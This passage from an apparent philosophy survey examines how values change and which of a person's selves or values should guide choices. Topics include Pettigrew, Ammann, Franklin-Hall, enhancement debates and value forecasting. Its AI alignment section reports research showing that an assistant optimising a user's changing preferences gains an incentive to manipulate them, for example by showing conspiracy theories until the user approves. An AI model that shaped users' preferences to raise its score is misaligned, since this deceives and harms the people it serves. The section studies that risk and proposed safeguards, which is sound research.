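Aneri's present self chooses the weights, and may base them on how close her other selves are to her. Her present values therefore seem to regain much of the authority that the average was meant to share among her selves. The philosopher Sarah Moss made a related point to Pettigrew, that if Aneri cares about her later selves, her present utilities already reflect that concern, so she doesn't need a separate rule for combining them with those of her other selves. Pettigrew replies that what Aneri values now is different from the utilities she should use to decide, and that the rule is a way to get from one to the other.

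A defender of the present-aim theory could answer that the weights only express how much Aneri now cares about her other selves. But Pettigrew's view differs from the present-aim theory if she doesn't care about them. In the Open for Debate essay, he says that she would still have something like a moral duty to give some weight to the future selves her choice affects, though she might be allowed to give her present values a bit more. The simplest version of the present-aim theory includes no such duty, though Parfit's critical version could.

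Even with this duty, Pettigrew admits that people have a lot of freedom in setting the weights. If Aneri gives her later self a weight of 0.45, she should join the police on Pettigrew's figures but choose conservation on the figures in the table. Susanne Burri argues in her *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves* (2022) that this freedom makes the rule much less useful in practice. Her example is Fernando, who can irrevocably commit a tenth of his pension to effective charities. He wants to do this now but knows that once he retires he will prefer to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. The rule can recommend either option, depending on his weights. If he favours the self he is closest to, he should commit the money.

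Burri then reverses the case, so that Fernanda wants the portraits now but will want to give to charity when she retires. Here closeness favours the portraits, but Burri thinks Fernanda could reasonably give more weight to her retired self, whose values are morally better. She points out that Pettigrew can allow this, since he never claimed to have listed everything that might affect the weights. She recommends the book anyway, because she doubts that any work in decision theory could give much more practical guidance.

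Her suggestion is attractive, but someone has to judge which values are morally better. If Fernanda uses her present standards, her present values have authority again. If she appeals to an objective standard, she needs some of the realism Pettigrew wanted to avoid. He could accept a little realism, since he already grants that some things are objectively better than others, and charity may well be objectively better than pet portraits. That would help Fernanda but not Aneri, since neither of Aneri's jobs is obviously more virtuous.

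How the later values came about might also matter. Suppose the police academy secretly hypnotised its recruits into loving conformity. The officer who graduated would still give her job an 11, and unless Aneri adjusted the weights, that score would count as much as one from an officer who had come to value conformity because she saw how it kept her colleagues safe.

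## 2023 to 2026: standards for telling acceptable from unacceptable value change

Pettigrew's weighted average doesn't by itself distinguish the hypnotised police officer from the one who had a reason to value conformity. Since 2023 several writers have asked how a person's new values came about, rather than which of the person's selves should count for more. They ask what makes a value change legitimate and so gives the new values a claim to replace the old.

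### Ammann on self-determination

In 2023 the researcher Nora Ammann argued that people can't simply refuse to let their values change. Nobody starts life with complete knowledge of the world, and human minds are limited, so people keep meeting situations they have never considered. New contraceptives, for example, raised questions about sex and marriage that earlier generations had not faced. Ammann thought that people sometimes have to replace, add or refine a value to deal with such situations. A person might take honesty to mean not saying false things, then decide that it also rules out misleading people with true statements.

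A critic could say that Clara valued honesty in the wider sense all along and has only now noticed. Ammann answered that a change is genuine if it could have gone another way. A child who hates violence may become a pacifist, or may come to think that only a strong state can keep the peace. This example is weak because the two adults might disagree only about what prevents violence, which is a question of fact. Still, it seems unlikely that people already have hidden attitudes to everything they will ever meet.

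The argument shows that a person can't avoid every change, but not that they have to give up any particular value. The nurse has already thought about living abroad, and nothing new forces her to stop putting her family first. People who want to protect their values therefore need a way to decide which changes to resist.

Ammann proposed judging a change by the process that produced it. She took the word "legitimacy" from political philosophy, where a fairly elected government can be legitimate even if it governs badly. In her main example, Daniel finds jazz boring but suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening to it and comes to love it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Both end up loving jazz, so its merits can't explain why only Elsa's change seems wrong. Ammann explained this by saying that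 Daniel directed the process himself and could have slowed or stopped it at any point. She also described Finley, who becomes obsessed with jazz because a website keeps recommending videos about it. Nobody coerced Finley, but Finley didn't set out to love jazz either, and such sites can encourage compulsive habits. Ammann thought this case was partly legitimate and partly not.

Being able to stop does little to protect someone who no longer wants to. After a year, neither Daniel nor Elsa wants to give up jazz. The standard therefore has to depend on whether they could think critically about the change while it was happening, which is harder to establish than whether they could have stopped.

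A commenter objected that some changes are acceptable even if nobody can interrupt them, and compared them to crossing a hanging bridge, where stopping halfway is dangerous. The commenter saw nothing wrong with such a change if the person's present self and idealised self would both endorse it. An alcoholic who asks a clinic to keep him in for a month seems to be an example. Ammann saw the appeal of the objection, but she doubted that each person has a single idealised self, or that anyone could know what it would accept. She admitted that her standard would sometimes rule out good results. For example, it would normally forbid pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful. She accepted this because she thought abandoning legitimacy risked much worse.

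### The Revision Model

Elsa can presumably still understand what it was like not to care about jazz. People with dementia may lose that understanding of their former values. Franklin-Hall (2024), in *Remaining True to Ourselves*, discusses Ms Bell, who has fairly advanced dementia and takes joy in giving family heirlooms to neighbours and friends. Her daughter Claire knows that Ms Bell used to care a great deal about keeping them in the family. When Claire reminds her of this, Ms Bell jokes and changes the subject. Franklin-Hall asks whether Ms Bell's former value still affects what is good for her. He leaves open what Claire should do, which also depends on other things.

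He opposes two views. On the Presentist Model, only things a person can still care about can affect their present interests, so the heirlooms no longer matter. On the Status Model, which he attributes to the philosophers Ronald Dworkin and Agnieszka Jaworska, a person's present outlook has sole authority as long as they can still form the right kind of attitude to anything. Once they lose that ability, their former values count again. Dworkin thought the attitude had to be a view about one's life as a whole, while Jaworska came to think that caring about something was enough.

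Ms Bell still cares about making people happy, so on Jaworska's version the heirlooms don't matter. But suppose this is true when she is eighty-five, and by eighty-eight she can no longer care about anything. Keeping the heirlooms would then be irrelevant to her good at eighty-five but part of it again at eighty-eight. Claire might have to rescue them when Ms Bell is eighty-five for the sake of an interest that will return. Franklin-Hall finds this strange, because he thinks the importance of a former value should depend on how the person now relates to that value, not on whether they still care about something unrelated.

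Franklin-Hall's own view, the Revision Model, starts from the reason present values normally count. An onlooker may share neither a person's old values nor their new ones, and each set is mistaken by the standards of the other. Franklin-Hall argues that people make up their minds over time, starting from what they already think. An onlooker who weighs the old values against the new ignores that the person has revised the old ones. He doesn't appeal to people growing wiser, because bystanders could then overrule anyone whose judgement had got worse. If he is right, an average like Pettigrew's is a poor guide to what is good for someone, because it can count a value they have considered and rejected.

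But people can revise a value only if they can still understand and appreciate it. Franklin-Hall calls people "answerable" for a change if it makes sense to ask them why their view changed. If Ms Bell can no longer grasp why the heirlooms mattered, the disease has removed the value without her rejecting it. The value therefore keeps some authority over what is good for her, alongside her present pleasure in giving things away.

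When the two conflict, Franklin-Hall suggests imagining Ms Bell as she was just before the illness. This earlier Ms Bell watches her present self, sympathises with her, and knows that she is about to become her. Perhaps she would ask Claire to save a few favourite pieces and let her present self give away the rest. Franklin-Hall consults the earlier self because only she can consider both points of view. (With enhancement, only the later self might be able to understand both.) The method requires Claire to guess a lot, but so do most decisions made on someone else's behalf.

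Franklin-Hall uses the story of Jay to answer a presentist who could insist that nothing benefits people unless they welcome it at the time, or would if they knew of it. Jay longs for his daughter to forgive him. She leaves a message saying that she does, but he is so ill that it only annoys him, and he dies without recovering. It seems wrong to say that her forgiveness did him no good. We naturally ask how Jay would have felt if he had been himself, and Franklin-Hall thinks it is then a short step to counting the values Ms Bell never revised. The step seems longer than he suggests, because Jay presumably still loved his daughter and would have been glad of the message if he had recovered, whereas Ms Bell's concern for the heirlooms may have gone for good.

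Some people living with dementia object to having others act as caretakers of their past. Franklin-Hall takes this objection seriously and replies that his model, unlike Dworkin's, always gives some weight to what a person cares about now. He also warns that a diagnosis doesn't show that someone has lost the ability to change their mind.

Many changes that Ammann would question are acceptable under the Revision Model. A man who lets his ideals fade because he is busy is still answerable for the change, provided he could have reflected on them. By this test, the nurse's new love of independence would have full authority over her good even if she had drifted into it. Elsa's love of jazz might also pass this test, because Franklin-Hall deliberately sets manipulation aside. An acceptable standard probably needs to cover both Franklin-Hall's question of what people can still understand after a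 change and Ammann's question of how the change happened.

### Whether changed preferences can be autonomous

Many philosophers would say that Elsa's love of jazz isn't autonomous, meaning that it isn't really her own. On a common account, a preference is autonomous if the person would endorse it on reflection. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, asks when the person has to endorse it. If they have to endorse it while they have it, an addict's preferences may count as autonomous, and so may Elsa's. If they have to endorse it beforehand, many contented parents' priorities won't count, because the parents wouldn't have endorsed them before having children. Asking people afterwards doesn't help either, since the parent nudged into adopting might be grateful even for subliminal messages and emotional blackmail.

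It is also unclear whether autonomy belongs to the whole person or to each successive self. In Pettigrew's example, he wants to spend five minutes on social media, but he knows that once he logs on he will want to stay for thirty, and that afterwards he will wish he had stopped at five. Installing an app that cuts him off would make his tempted self less autonomous by removing the option that self would have chosen, but it would help the whole person live as he mostly wants to. Few people would worry about the tempted self, because he lasts half an hour and Pettigrew disowns his preference both before and after. Parfit's young Russian also restricted a later self's options in advance, but that self might last for decades. Pettigrew offers no solution to these problems.

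### Which preferences an AI should serve

An AI assistant meant to do what a person wants faces a similar problem, and it may also change what the person wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical user, Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food and later asks it to order some. In the paper's mathematical model of such cases, each action by the AI gets a score based on the person's preferences and may also change those preferences. Anyone who wants to rank whole courses of action has to decide which preferences to use for scoring each step.

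In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob now scores being shown them at −100. But they would turn him into a conspiracy theorist, who would score the same thing at 100. If the AI shows them on three days running, the total depends on which preferences count:

Each day's own preferences: −100 + 100 + 100 = 100

Bob's original preferences: −100 − 100 − 100 = −300

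Bob's final preferences: 100 + 100 + 100 = 300

If doing nothing scores 0, an AI that serves either his preferences day by day or his final ones should turn him into a conspiracy theorist. An AI that serves his original preferences would not, but if he had started as a conspiracy theorist, it would keep him one. Serving a person's original preferences can also make him miserable. In a variation on Parfit's story about poetry, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An AI serving his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

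Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers and find a fault in each:

| Preferences the AI serves | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | It pays to make people easier to please |
| Those they have at the end | It pays even more, because earlier objections don't count |
| Those they had at the start | The AI may lock them in, or cause misery as with Derek |
| Those they would have had at each time without the AI | The AI can't help them improve on these, and may still influence them badly |
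| Those they have at each moment, provided the AI doesn't affect how they change | The AI may be able to do almost nothing |
| Those they have now, looking only one step ahead | The AI is less useful and may still offer clickbait |
| One set that somebody has picked out as correct | Somebody has to pick it, and serving it may still change the person |
| All the sets they could come to have, each with a veto | Often the AI may do nothing at all |

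The last answer uses a condition that Carroll and colleagues call unambiguous desirability. A policy for the AI meets the condition if, for every set of preferences θ that the person could come to have,

Expected value of the policy, judged by θ ≥ expected value of doing nothing, judged by θ

Among the policies that pass, the AI should follow one that can't be made better according to some of the person's possible preferences without being made worse according to others. This allows the AI to influence people, but only in ways that none of their possible selves would consider worse than doing nothing. In Bob's case, only doing nothing passes, because the conspiracy theories are worse than that according to his original preferences.

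Bricker had refused to consult all of a person's possible selves because he thought them a shabby lot. Unambiguous desirability gives each of them a veto, including selves who will never exist. It also favours whatever would happen without the AI. An assistant may not persuade the nurse to stay if she is about to emigrate, because the values she would acquire abroad count against it, or to emigrate if she is about to stay, because her present values count against that.

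Carroll and colleagues doubt that the scores alone can settle such cases. If Bob were afraid to leave his house and the AI could coax him outdoors, the scores might be the same, but most people would want the AI to change him. The researchers are still cautiously hopeful, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count.

### Telling revision from noise

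A standard for acceptable value change would be hard to apply if nobody could tell when a person's values had changed. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The descriptions gave eight facts about each patient, including how many children they had, how much they used to drink and how many years of life they would gain. Participants made sixty choices in each of up to five sessions, spread over as much as two weeks. Six pairs appeared twice in every session, with the details reordered to make them harder to recognise. The analysis covers the 404 people who passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions.

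On average, participants changed their answers to the same pair between 6 and 20 per cent of the time, and more often when the choice was difficult. The researchers also estimated how much weight each person gave to each fact in each session. The half of the sample with steadier answers tended to rely more and more on the facts that mattered most to them. Of the rest, 55 kept roughly the same weights even though their answers changed, while the weights of 153 shifted considerably.

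Some of this may be moral progress. People who came to rely on fewer facts may have worked out what they really cared about, or they may have been tired and looking for a shortcut. Keswani and colleagues conclude that people's choices alone can't distinguish these explanations, because the choices don't include their reasons. Some of the changes may not involve values. Someone who thinks two patients have almost equal claims could choose one on Monday and the other on Thursday while still caring about the same things.

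The study covered only days, and its participants were members of the public making imaginary decisions, so it is weak evidence about how values change over decades. But it does show why the Revision Model is difficult for an outside observer to apply. Franklin-Hall would ask people why they changed their minds, and the researchers also want future studies to collect reasons. Reasons would help, though people may invent one for a change that came from boredom.

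### A proposal to limit influence

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that unambiguous desirability would too often recommend inaction. They think AI systems will influence people's preferences whatever designers do, so designers should decide what kinds of influence to allow. They propose five constraints. A system shouldn't set people's goals against their deeper commitments, for example by encouraging someone to work so hard to support their family that they neglect it. People should be able to endorse the result at the end, though this has the usual weakness of later approval. The system should limit how much it changes their preferences, and it shouldn't make them more mistaken about the facts. When it is unsure what they want, it should keep their options open.

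The limit on how far preferences may change is the most distinctive part, because it allows some influence without requiring every possible self to approve. At each point in time, designers would measure how far the person's expected preferences differ from those expected under a baseline, such as no AI or, in education, a human tutor.

Total influence = sum of the gaps at each time ≤ an agreed budget

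The sum counts a lasting change again at every measurement. Suppose a music program permanently raises a student's love of the piano by one point, and the budget is ten. If designers measure the gap monthly, the program will exceed its budget in the eleventh month, although the student hasn't changed since the first. Kanwal and Tran describe a second limit as governing the speed of change, but as written, it limits the size of the gap at any one time. Measuring how much the gap grows each month would solve both problems. Designers would still have to choose the baseline and the budget, which the proposal leaves open.

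### Whether any standard is neutral

Ammann wanted to condemn what the cult did to Elsa without taking a view about jazz. Her standard allows this, but it favors self-determination. A novice may enter a strict monastery because he wants obedience to reshape his will, and he may think he needs to lose the freedom to redirect the process. The standard also isn't quite neutral between the nurse's two sets of values. She may think her parents and brothers should have a large say in what sort of person she becomes if she puts family first, but she probably won't if she puts independence first.

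The other standards depend on values too. Franklin-Hall gives special authority to values that people can reflect on and give reasons for. Keswani and colleagues treat tiredness as a morally arbitrary influence, but someone who trusts first impressions might think long deliberation does more harm. Kanwal and Tran say that their constraints rest on normative choices and are not uniquely correct. They also admit that comparing people with how they would have developed if left alone is inadequate when that development includes addiction or prejudice. Unambiguous desirability treats all of a person's possible preferences alike, but it does so only by favouring whatever would have happened anyway.

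One way to avoid choosing a standard is to rely on what people would want if they were better informed. Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, think this works when preferences change through learning. It doesn't help when drift or an oppressive environment changes even a person's informed preferences, because the new ones are no better informed than the old. Tan and colleagues suggest that an AI assistant should follow standards suited to its role and negotiated by the people affected. Such an agreement could be fair, but people would still negotiate it using their present values.

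A realist may not object. If some values are correct, a good process is one that tends to lead people to them, and it needn't be neutral between good and bad reasoning. But the realist still has to identify those processes, and Street would ask how anyone could do so without relying on values of doubtful origin.

A subjectivist can settle some cases with a standard that both the old and the new values support. Suppose a recruitment agency gets the nurse to emigrate by forging a letter in which her parents urge her to go. She would object to this now, and probably still would after ten years of enjoying her independence. Both sets of values give her a reason to reconsider how she came to live as she does, and nobody has to decide whether family matters more than independence. This won't work for Elsa if the cult has also taught her that surrender to its leader is the way to wisdom, because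 she will now approve of how the cult changed her as well as of the music. Anyone who says the cult wronged her has to rely on their own view of good reasoning, or on the one she held before she joined.

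## 2003 to 2026: judging values altered by enhancement technologies

The cult changed what Elsa loved but left her with ordinary human senses and intelligence. Enhancement technologies, which alter the body or brain to increase people's abilities, might change those too. Someone with a new sense or several extra centuries of life would probably come to care about different things, and might understand things that nobody can now. It would then be hard to tell whether they had discovered something valuable or only acquired a new taste.

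### Posthuman goods as present values

Transhumanists want people to be free to use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing. Some hope to become posthuman, with capacities far beyond those of any present human being. In *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom (2003) argued that pursuing this goal need not mean replacing human values with those of some other creature, because some posthuman goods may already be values for people living today.

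He relied on a theory of value by the philosopher David Lewis. As Bostrom states it, a thing counts as a value for someone exactly when that person would want to want it under two conditions: they are fully acquainted with it, and they are thinking about it as clearly as they can. A smoker wants cigarettes but may wish the craving would go away. If the smoker would still wish this under those conditions, cigarettes are not a value for them. The theory is a form of subjectivism that gives authority to idealised values, and Bostrom applies it to enhancement like this:

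1. Something is a value for people now if they would want to want it on full acquaintance and after clear thought.
2. Some posthuman ways of living may meet this condition.
3. People can't be fully acquainted with those ways of living yet, because they lack the necessary senses or brainpower.
4. So some posthuman ways of living may be values for people now, even if nobody yet wants them or wants to want them.

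Suppose Tom has never wished he could sense magnetic fields, as some animals can, but would be glad to want this sense if he knew what it was like. On Lewis's theory, the sense is already a value for him, so an implant that provided it would serve his present values instead of replacing them. Bostrom thinks we may be as badly placed to appreciate a posthuman life as chimpanzees are to understand what people get out of philosophy.

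Vaccari (2019), in *Why Should We Become Posthuman?*, objects that people can't act on reasons they don't understand. Someone who has never been kite-surfing can still have a reason to try it if they know that it is safe and that they like flying. If posthuman goods are as far beyond us as Bostrom suggests, nobody can describe them in terms that would give us a similar reason.

This objection goes a little too far, because it can be sensible to open a sealed box without knowing its contents if similar boxes have often contained something good. But nobody has opened a box of this kind. Bostrom shows that there may be great goods we can't yet appreciate, but not that they are likely, and there may be equally unfamiliar harms. His argument therefore supports small, reversible experiments much more strongly than a permanent transformation.

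### Whether a much altered judge still speaks for us

In *Dispositional theories of value*, Lewis (2009) summarizes his theory and lists questions it has to answer, including which conditions are ideal for valuing something and who "we" are. Both questions are hard to answer when people have to change to become acquainted with the thing they are judging.

Suppose one clinic gives Tom an organ that detects magnetic fields and does nothing else to him. A second clinic gives him the same organ but also alters his brain so that he will love whatever the organ detects. Either way, Tom ends up delighted and wants to go on wanting the experience. But only the first clinic's result is good evidence that the magnetic sense was already a value for him. A treatment that makes Tom love something doesn't show that he was already disposed to love it, just as heating sand into clear glass doesn't show that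 the sand was already transparent.

We can sometimes tell the two apart by looking at what else has changed. If Tom now also adores the hum of his refrigerator, the clinic has probably changed his tastes in general. If an enhancement increases intelligence, it may be impossible to tell. Bostrom imagines a mind that could read every book in the Library of Congress and remember them all perfectly. A person with such a mind might lose interest in talking to their old friends, either because they now understood something about those conversations that they had missed before or just because they had become harder to please. Radical enhancement also worsens Bykvist's problem that a person's idealised values depend on their psychological make-up, since they may need a different make-up to become fully informed.

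Bostrom considers a related doubt about whether a posthuman could be the same person as the human they used to be. He compares it to an old puzzle about souls that lose many of their bodily attributes before they enter heaven. He thinks that adding capacities threatens a person's identity less than removing them, especially if the person keeps their most important memories, activities and feelings. Education, for example, can transform someone's intellectual life without ending their existence.

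That seems right, but it doesn't show that the altered person's judgement should count for the earlier one. The young man in Nagel's example remains the same person when he comes to prefer security to risk, yet Parfit denied that he should act now on his future values. *Why I want to be a posthuman when I grow up* (Bostrom, 2013) lists other reasons someone might doubt that becoming posthuman would be good for them, including their commitments to particular people and projects. For example, a woman who would be delighted with a posthuman life may have promised to spend her present life with her husband.

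Bostrom advises exploring carefully and in stages, because people may not know which parts of themselves they are willing to give up until they understand the alternatives.

### The reversal test

The judgement of unenhanced people may be unreliable too, if they reject a change only because they are used to things as they are. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, call this status quo bias. They cite a study of two groups of electricity customers in California, one with a much more reliable supply than the other. Each group chose among six combinations of reliability and price. About 60 per cent of customers with the more reliable service chose to keep it, as did 58 per cent of those with the cheaper, less reliable one. In each group, fewer than 6 per cent chose the service the other group had.

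Bostrom and Ord propose a test for this bias. Someone who thinks that making people more intelligent would have bad consequences overall should ask whether making people less intelligent would also be bad. If they think it would, they are claiming that a small change in either direction would make things worse. Intelligence could have settled at many levels, so it would be a surprising coincidence if the present one were best, and they need to explain why it is.

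People can sometimes justify keeping things as they are. Evolution has probably given people hearts of about the right size for their bodies. The metric system may be better than the American one, but switching would be expensive. A change may also be too risky, or may turn someone into a different person. Bostrom and Ord think that none of these reasons justifies rejecting greater intelligence.

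They add a second test for people who find one of the explanations convincing. Suppose a poison that nobody can remove gets into the water supply and causes mild brain damage. Doctors offer a permanent gene therapy that raises intelligence just enough to make up for it, and everyone agrees to take it. Years later the poison starts to disappear, so people will become more intelligent than they were before the poisoning. Hardly anyone would add fresh poison to prevent this. People who wouldn't are accepting much the same result as if they had taken the therapy when the water was clean.

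This test is a good way to find inconsistencies, though Bostrom and Ord acknowledge that it is less decisive for very large changes, such as radical enhancement. Someone who thinks eighty years is too short for a life can reasonably think ten thousand would be too long.

The test is also unhelpful when the change affects the values people use to judge the change. A man who endorses his present degree of concern for fairness will probably think that caring less would make him unjust and caring more would make him pedantic. He can explain why his present level is best, but he would have had a similar explanation if he had started at a different level. The test can show whether he applies his values consistently to intelligence or life span, but not whether those values have the authority to judge the ones he might have later.

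### Nebel on conserving what people value

Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, argues that favouring the status quo is sometimes rational, but not merely because it is the status quo. He imagines a genie offering to move British traffic to the right-hand side of the road, changing all the signs and everyone's memories at no cost. Many people would see no reason to refuse. In the Book of Job, by contrast, God lets Satan kill Job's children and later gives Job ten more. Job had reason to prefer keeping the children he already had, however good the new ones were.

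Nebel uses Cohen's bias in favour of existing valuable things to explain the difference. A person who opposes both raising and lowering human intelligence can say that either change would damage existing ways of life. Nebel says this only partly answers the reversal test, because the benefits of greater intelligence may matter more.

In the story of the poisoned water, the rise in intelligence when the poison disappears would disturb people's way of life much as an enhancement would. If people would not add even a little poison to prevent this, their reason to preserve their way of life must be fairly weak compared with the benefits of thinking better. The reason may be stronger when an enhancement would weaken a particular attachment, such as a father's love for his son, because greater intelligence would not obviously make up for that loss.

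The blog post *Against Conservatism About Value* objects that Cohen's principle is just status quo bias turned into a theory. That bias may well explain the principle's appeal, but it doesn't show that Job should have been indifferent to the exchange. Janhonen, in *Wisdom of the Established Pattern*, defends the bias itself, suggesting that such inclinations probably have some lasting adaptive value. Bostrom and Ord had already answered this kind of defence well, arguing that a trait that helped our ancestors reproduce may do little to improve anyone's life today.

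### Agar's case for human standards

The philosopher Nicholas Agar supports moderate enhancement, which improves people's abilities to levels within or close to what is currently possible for human beings. He rejects radical enhancement, which would take those abilities far beyond that. A treatment that let an ordinary runner keep up with today's elite athletes would be moderate. One that let people live much longer than Jeanne Calment, who died in 1997 at 122, would be radical. Agar set out this view in *Humanity's End* (2010) and *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014), which Blackford (2021) quotes and criticises in *Destiny and Desire*.

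Agar thinks that members of one species may properly value experiences and ways of life that have no value for members of another. He calls this species relativism, and he concludes that people should judge enhancements by human standards. A thousandfold improvement in memory would be a huge gain if judged only by the increase in ability, but by human standards it could be a loss if it left people with less of what they value as human beings.

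Agar also argues that radical enhancement would change the standards a person uses to judge it. Enhancement might be a poor decision by a person's original values, yet they might be glad of it afterwards because of the values it gave them. Agar doesn't think being glad makes it a good decision.

Most of Agar's worries about much longer lives concern the people who would live them. If they no longer aged, nearly all their deaths would be from accidents or violence, and those who died could lose centuries of life. Agar predicts that they would become too afraid of death to take ordinary risks. He mentions that Aubrey de Grey, a well-known advocate of life extension, is afraid of driving. He also worries that people would lose their attachments to those they now love and the causes they now support.

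### Blackford's reply to Agar

Blackford agrees with Agar that no values have authority over people independently of what those people care about. He considers an alternative from Ted Chu, who argues in a 2014 book that humanity's purpose is to create intelligent cosmic beings and that human happiness matters only as a step towards this. Blackford asks why anyone should adopt such a goal if it serves nothing they already value, and he doesn't find a convincing answer in Chu's book.

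But Blackford doubts that Agar can rely on a single human standard. People everywhere care about their own survival and their children, and most have some sympathy for strangers, but they disagree deeply about what else makes a life good. Any other values that everyone shares may include a wish to escape human limits, such as the frailty of old age, so having human values doesn't commit anyone to remaining human. Blackford thinks Agar would do better to appeal to whatever values he and his readers actually share.

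Blackford's own answer is that we plausibly have no alternative to choosing by our current values. This is true in the sense that the nurse's present self makes the choice, even if she chooses to defer to the person she would become abroad. But it doesn't follow that only her present values can give her reasons. Pettigrew would agree that her present self has to choose, but would still say she should give some weight to the values of the selves who will live with the result. To exclude those values, Blackford needs a further argument like Parfit's.

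He can avoid much of this dispute because he thinks our current values already include some openness to change. Children generally want to grow up, and people choose to become parents, soldiers and doctors, though they may sense that they will come to care about different things. These choices would be very hard to explain if people wanted above all to keep their present values.

Radical enhancement differs because nobody has been through it. A medical student can watch doctors at work and ask how the job has changed them, but the first person to stop ageing will have no one to ask. Blackford borrows Callard's distinction between aspiring to a particular way of life and setting off on an open-ended adventure, and he thinks radical enhancement would be a high-risk adventure. He therefore recommends starting with moderate enhancements and stopping regularly to take stock.

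### Whether openness to some change permits any change

A person can be open to new values without welcoming all of them, just as a woman who wants new friends needn't befriend everyone she meets. Blackford says that enhancement shouldn't weaken people's sympathy for one another or the social bonds that depend on it, and that we should try to limit how bad the worst result could be, judged by our current values.

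His method might still allow changes that he would want to prevent. Suppose the people of a town score their concern for strangers at 10. They would accept a treatment that lowered it to 9 in return for much better health, but they would never agree to one that lowered it to 5. They take the treatment that lowers it to 9. At the next review they judge by the values they now have, and losing another point again seems worth the benefit. After five treatments their concern is at 5, although they followed their current values every time.

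They could prevent this by writing down their original standard and measuring the total change against it. But if they can never go beyond what the first generation would have tolerated, they can't learn anything that would have shocked it. Blackford is glad that our ancestors couldn't foresee today's values, because they might have prevented changes we now welcome, such as the weakening of many sexual taboos.

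A compromise would be to require the townspeople to find out why their values had changed once the total change reached the limit. They could continue only if they could give reasons that their earlier selves could have understood and examined. If their concern for strangers had fallen because a drug had blunted their feelings, they would have no such reason and should stop. Besides openness to change, this approach requires a view about which causes of change are acceptable.

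Small steps do help with ignorance, because once a few people have taken a treatment, others can see what happened to them. But those people may recommend it for the same reason Paul's vampires recommend becoming a vampire, so their factual reports are more useful than their enthusiasm. If treated people say they hardly ever ring their parents any more, the nurse can judge that change by her own values, whether or not they think it matters.

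### Forecasting which values will shift

A theory of value change therefore has to forecast which values will shift, explain what would cause the shift, and provide a standard for judging the result. People planning for new technologies often neglect the forecast. In *Axiological Futurism* (2021), Danaher complains that studies of the future tend to assume enormous changes in technology but hardly any in what people value.

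Danaher proposes a systematic study of how human values might change, and thinks they can change in three ways. People can start or stop considering something good or bad. They can widen or narrow the circle of beings whose interests count. Or they can rank the same goods and beings differently. If people who no longer aged still thought it good to raise children but cared more about travel, their ranking would have changed.

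Danaher divides the causes of changes in values into intellectual and material ones. An argument may persuade people that their values are inconsistent, or a new machine may change what they can do and what they need from one another. He thinks it is probably no accident that countries abolished slavery after the industrial revolution began, when machines had reduced the demand for slave labour. He expects most changes to have causes of both kinds, and would trace them by studying history, comparing cultures and running small psychological experiments. He wants to prepare people for a range of scenarios and doesn't hope for exact predictions.

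That range could be endless. Danaher mentions a world in which the only recognised good is the pleasure of scratching one's knees. Hopster (2022), in *Future value change*, suggests considering only realistic possibilities. A possibility is realistic if nothing we know rules it out and something positively supports it, such as a cause we understand or a similar change in the past. Some surprising changes meet this condition. Chastity has lost much of its moral importance in Western countries since the 1960s, and sustainability became a widely shared value only in the last decades of the twentieth century. Hopster thinks Danaher's list of possible goods is too fixed to allow for new values like sustainability.

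By this test, it is a realistic possibility that people would come to care less about raising children. Birth rates have dropped in most countries as lives have become longer, though this is only weak evidence, because people who have fewer children may care just as much about each of them. There are also plausible causes. People with centuries ahead of them could keep postponing parenthood, or a drug that slowed ageing might interfere with the hormones involved in parental attachment.

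### Why a forecast can't supply the standard

Suppose researchers could predict with certainty that nine out of ten people who took a life-extension drug would lose most of their interest in raising children, and could explain exactly how the drug did this. Someone who thought this would be a disaster could use the forecast to prevent it, while someone who thought it would be a liberation could use the forecast to bring it about sooner, and neither would be mistaken about the facts.

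Danaher accepts that predicting how values will change is different from deciding how they should change. He notes that some American judges have tried to rule on the right side of history. If they mean that later generations will agree with them, they are relying on a prediction, and later generations may be wrong. For example, a judge who correctly predicted that his country would turn to fascism would have no reason to adopt fascist values in advance.

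Hopster recommends concentrating on realistic changes that would also be risky, following an example from climate science. In 2014 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change thought it very unlikely that the Atlantic Gulf Stream would be overturned this century, but Hopster thinks planners should still take the possibility seriously because the harm would be so great. However, people may disagree about whether a change in values is harmful, whereas they mostly agree about the harm a flood does. Anyone who lists a loss of interest in children as a risk has already judged that it would be bad.

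### A longer life with less interest in children

Ruth is thirty and hopes to raise a family. Doctors offer her a treatment that will stop her ageing, so that she can expect to live to three hundred instead of eighty. People who have had it can still have children, but they care much less about raising them, and nearly all of them are glad of the change. These invented utilities show how Ruth would rate the two lives:

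| | Life with the treatment | Life without it |
|---|---|---|
| Judged by her present values | 6 | 10 |
| Judged by the values she would have after treatment | 12 | 4 |

Different standards give her different advice and require her to find out different things:

| Standard | Verdict | What Ruth would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Current values | Refuse | How much she now cares about a long life, about raising children and about staying open to change |
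| Later values | Accept | How treated people would rate both lives |
| Idealised values | Not settled | What she would want to want if she understood both lives, and which changes in her would count as better understanding |
| Weighted average | Accept if her later self gets more than two-thirds of the weight | All the ratings on a common scale, and the right weights |
| Process standard | Depends on the cause | How the treatment weakens the concern, and whether people can understand and resist this |

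By her current values she should refuse, because 10 is more than 6. But if the treatment also works at fifty, she could raise a family first, and her present values might favour that over either life in the table. She should then ask whether treated people also lose interest in children they already have. Her desire to raise children may also be conditional. If she wants to raise them only for as long as the desire lasts, losing it would frustrate nothing she cares about now.

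She can use the reversal test to check for status quo bias. If eighty years with her present concern for children seems better to her than three hundred years with less, she could ask whether she would give up twenty years of life to care about them more. She may say no because she already cares as much as she thinks she should. That answer is consistent, but it relies on the present values whose authority is in question.

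The treated Ruth would disagree and approve of the change. But the treatment would have caused her approval, much as having a child would make Deborah glad that she hadn't waited, so it may not show that the change was good for her. Ruth should find out whether treated people approve of everything that happens to them. If they are just as pleased when they break a leg or burn dinner, their approval is no evidence that they are better off.

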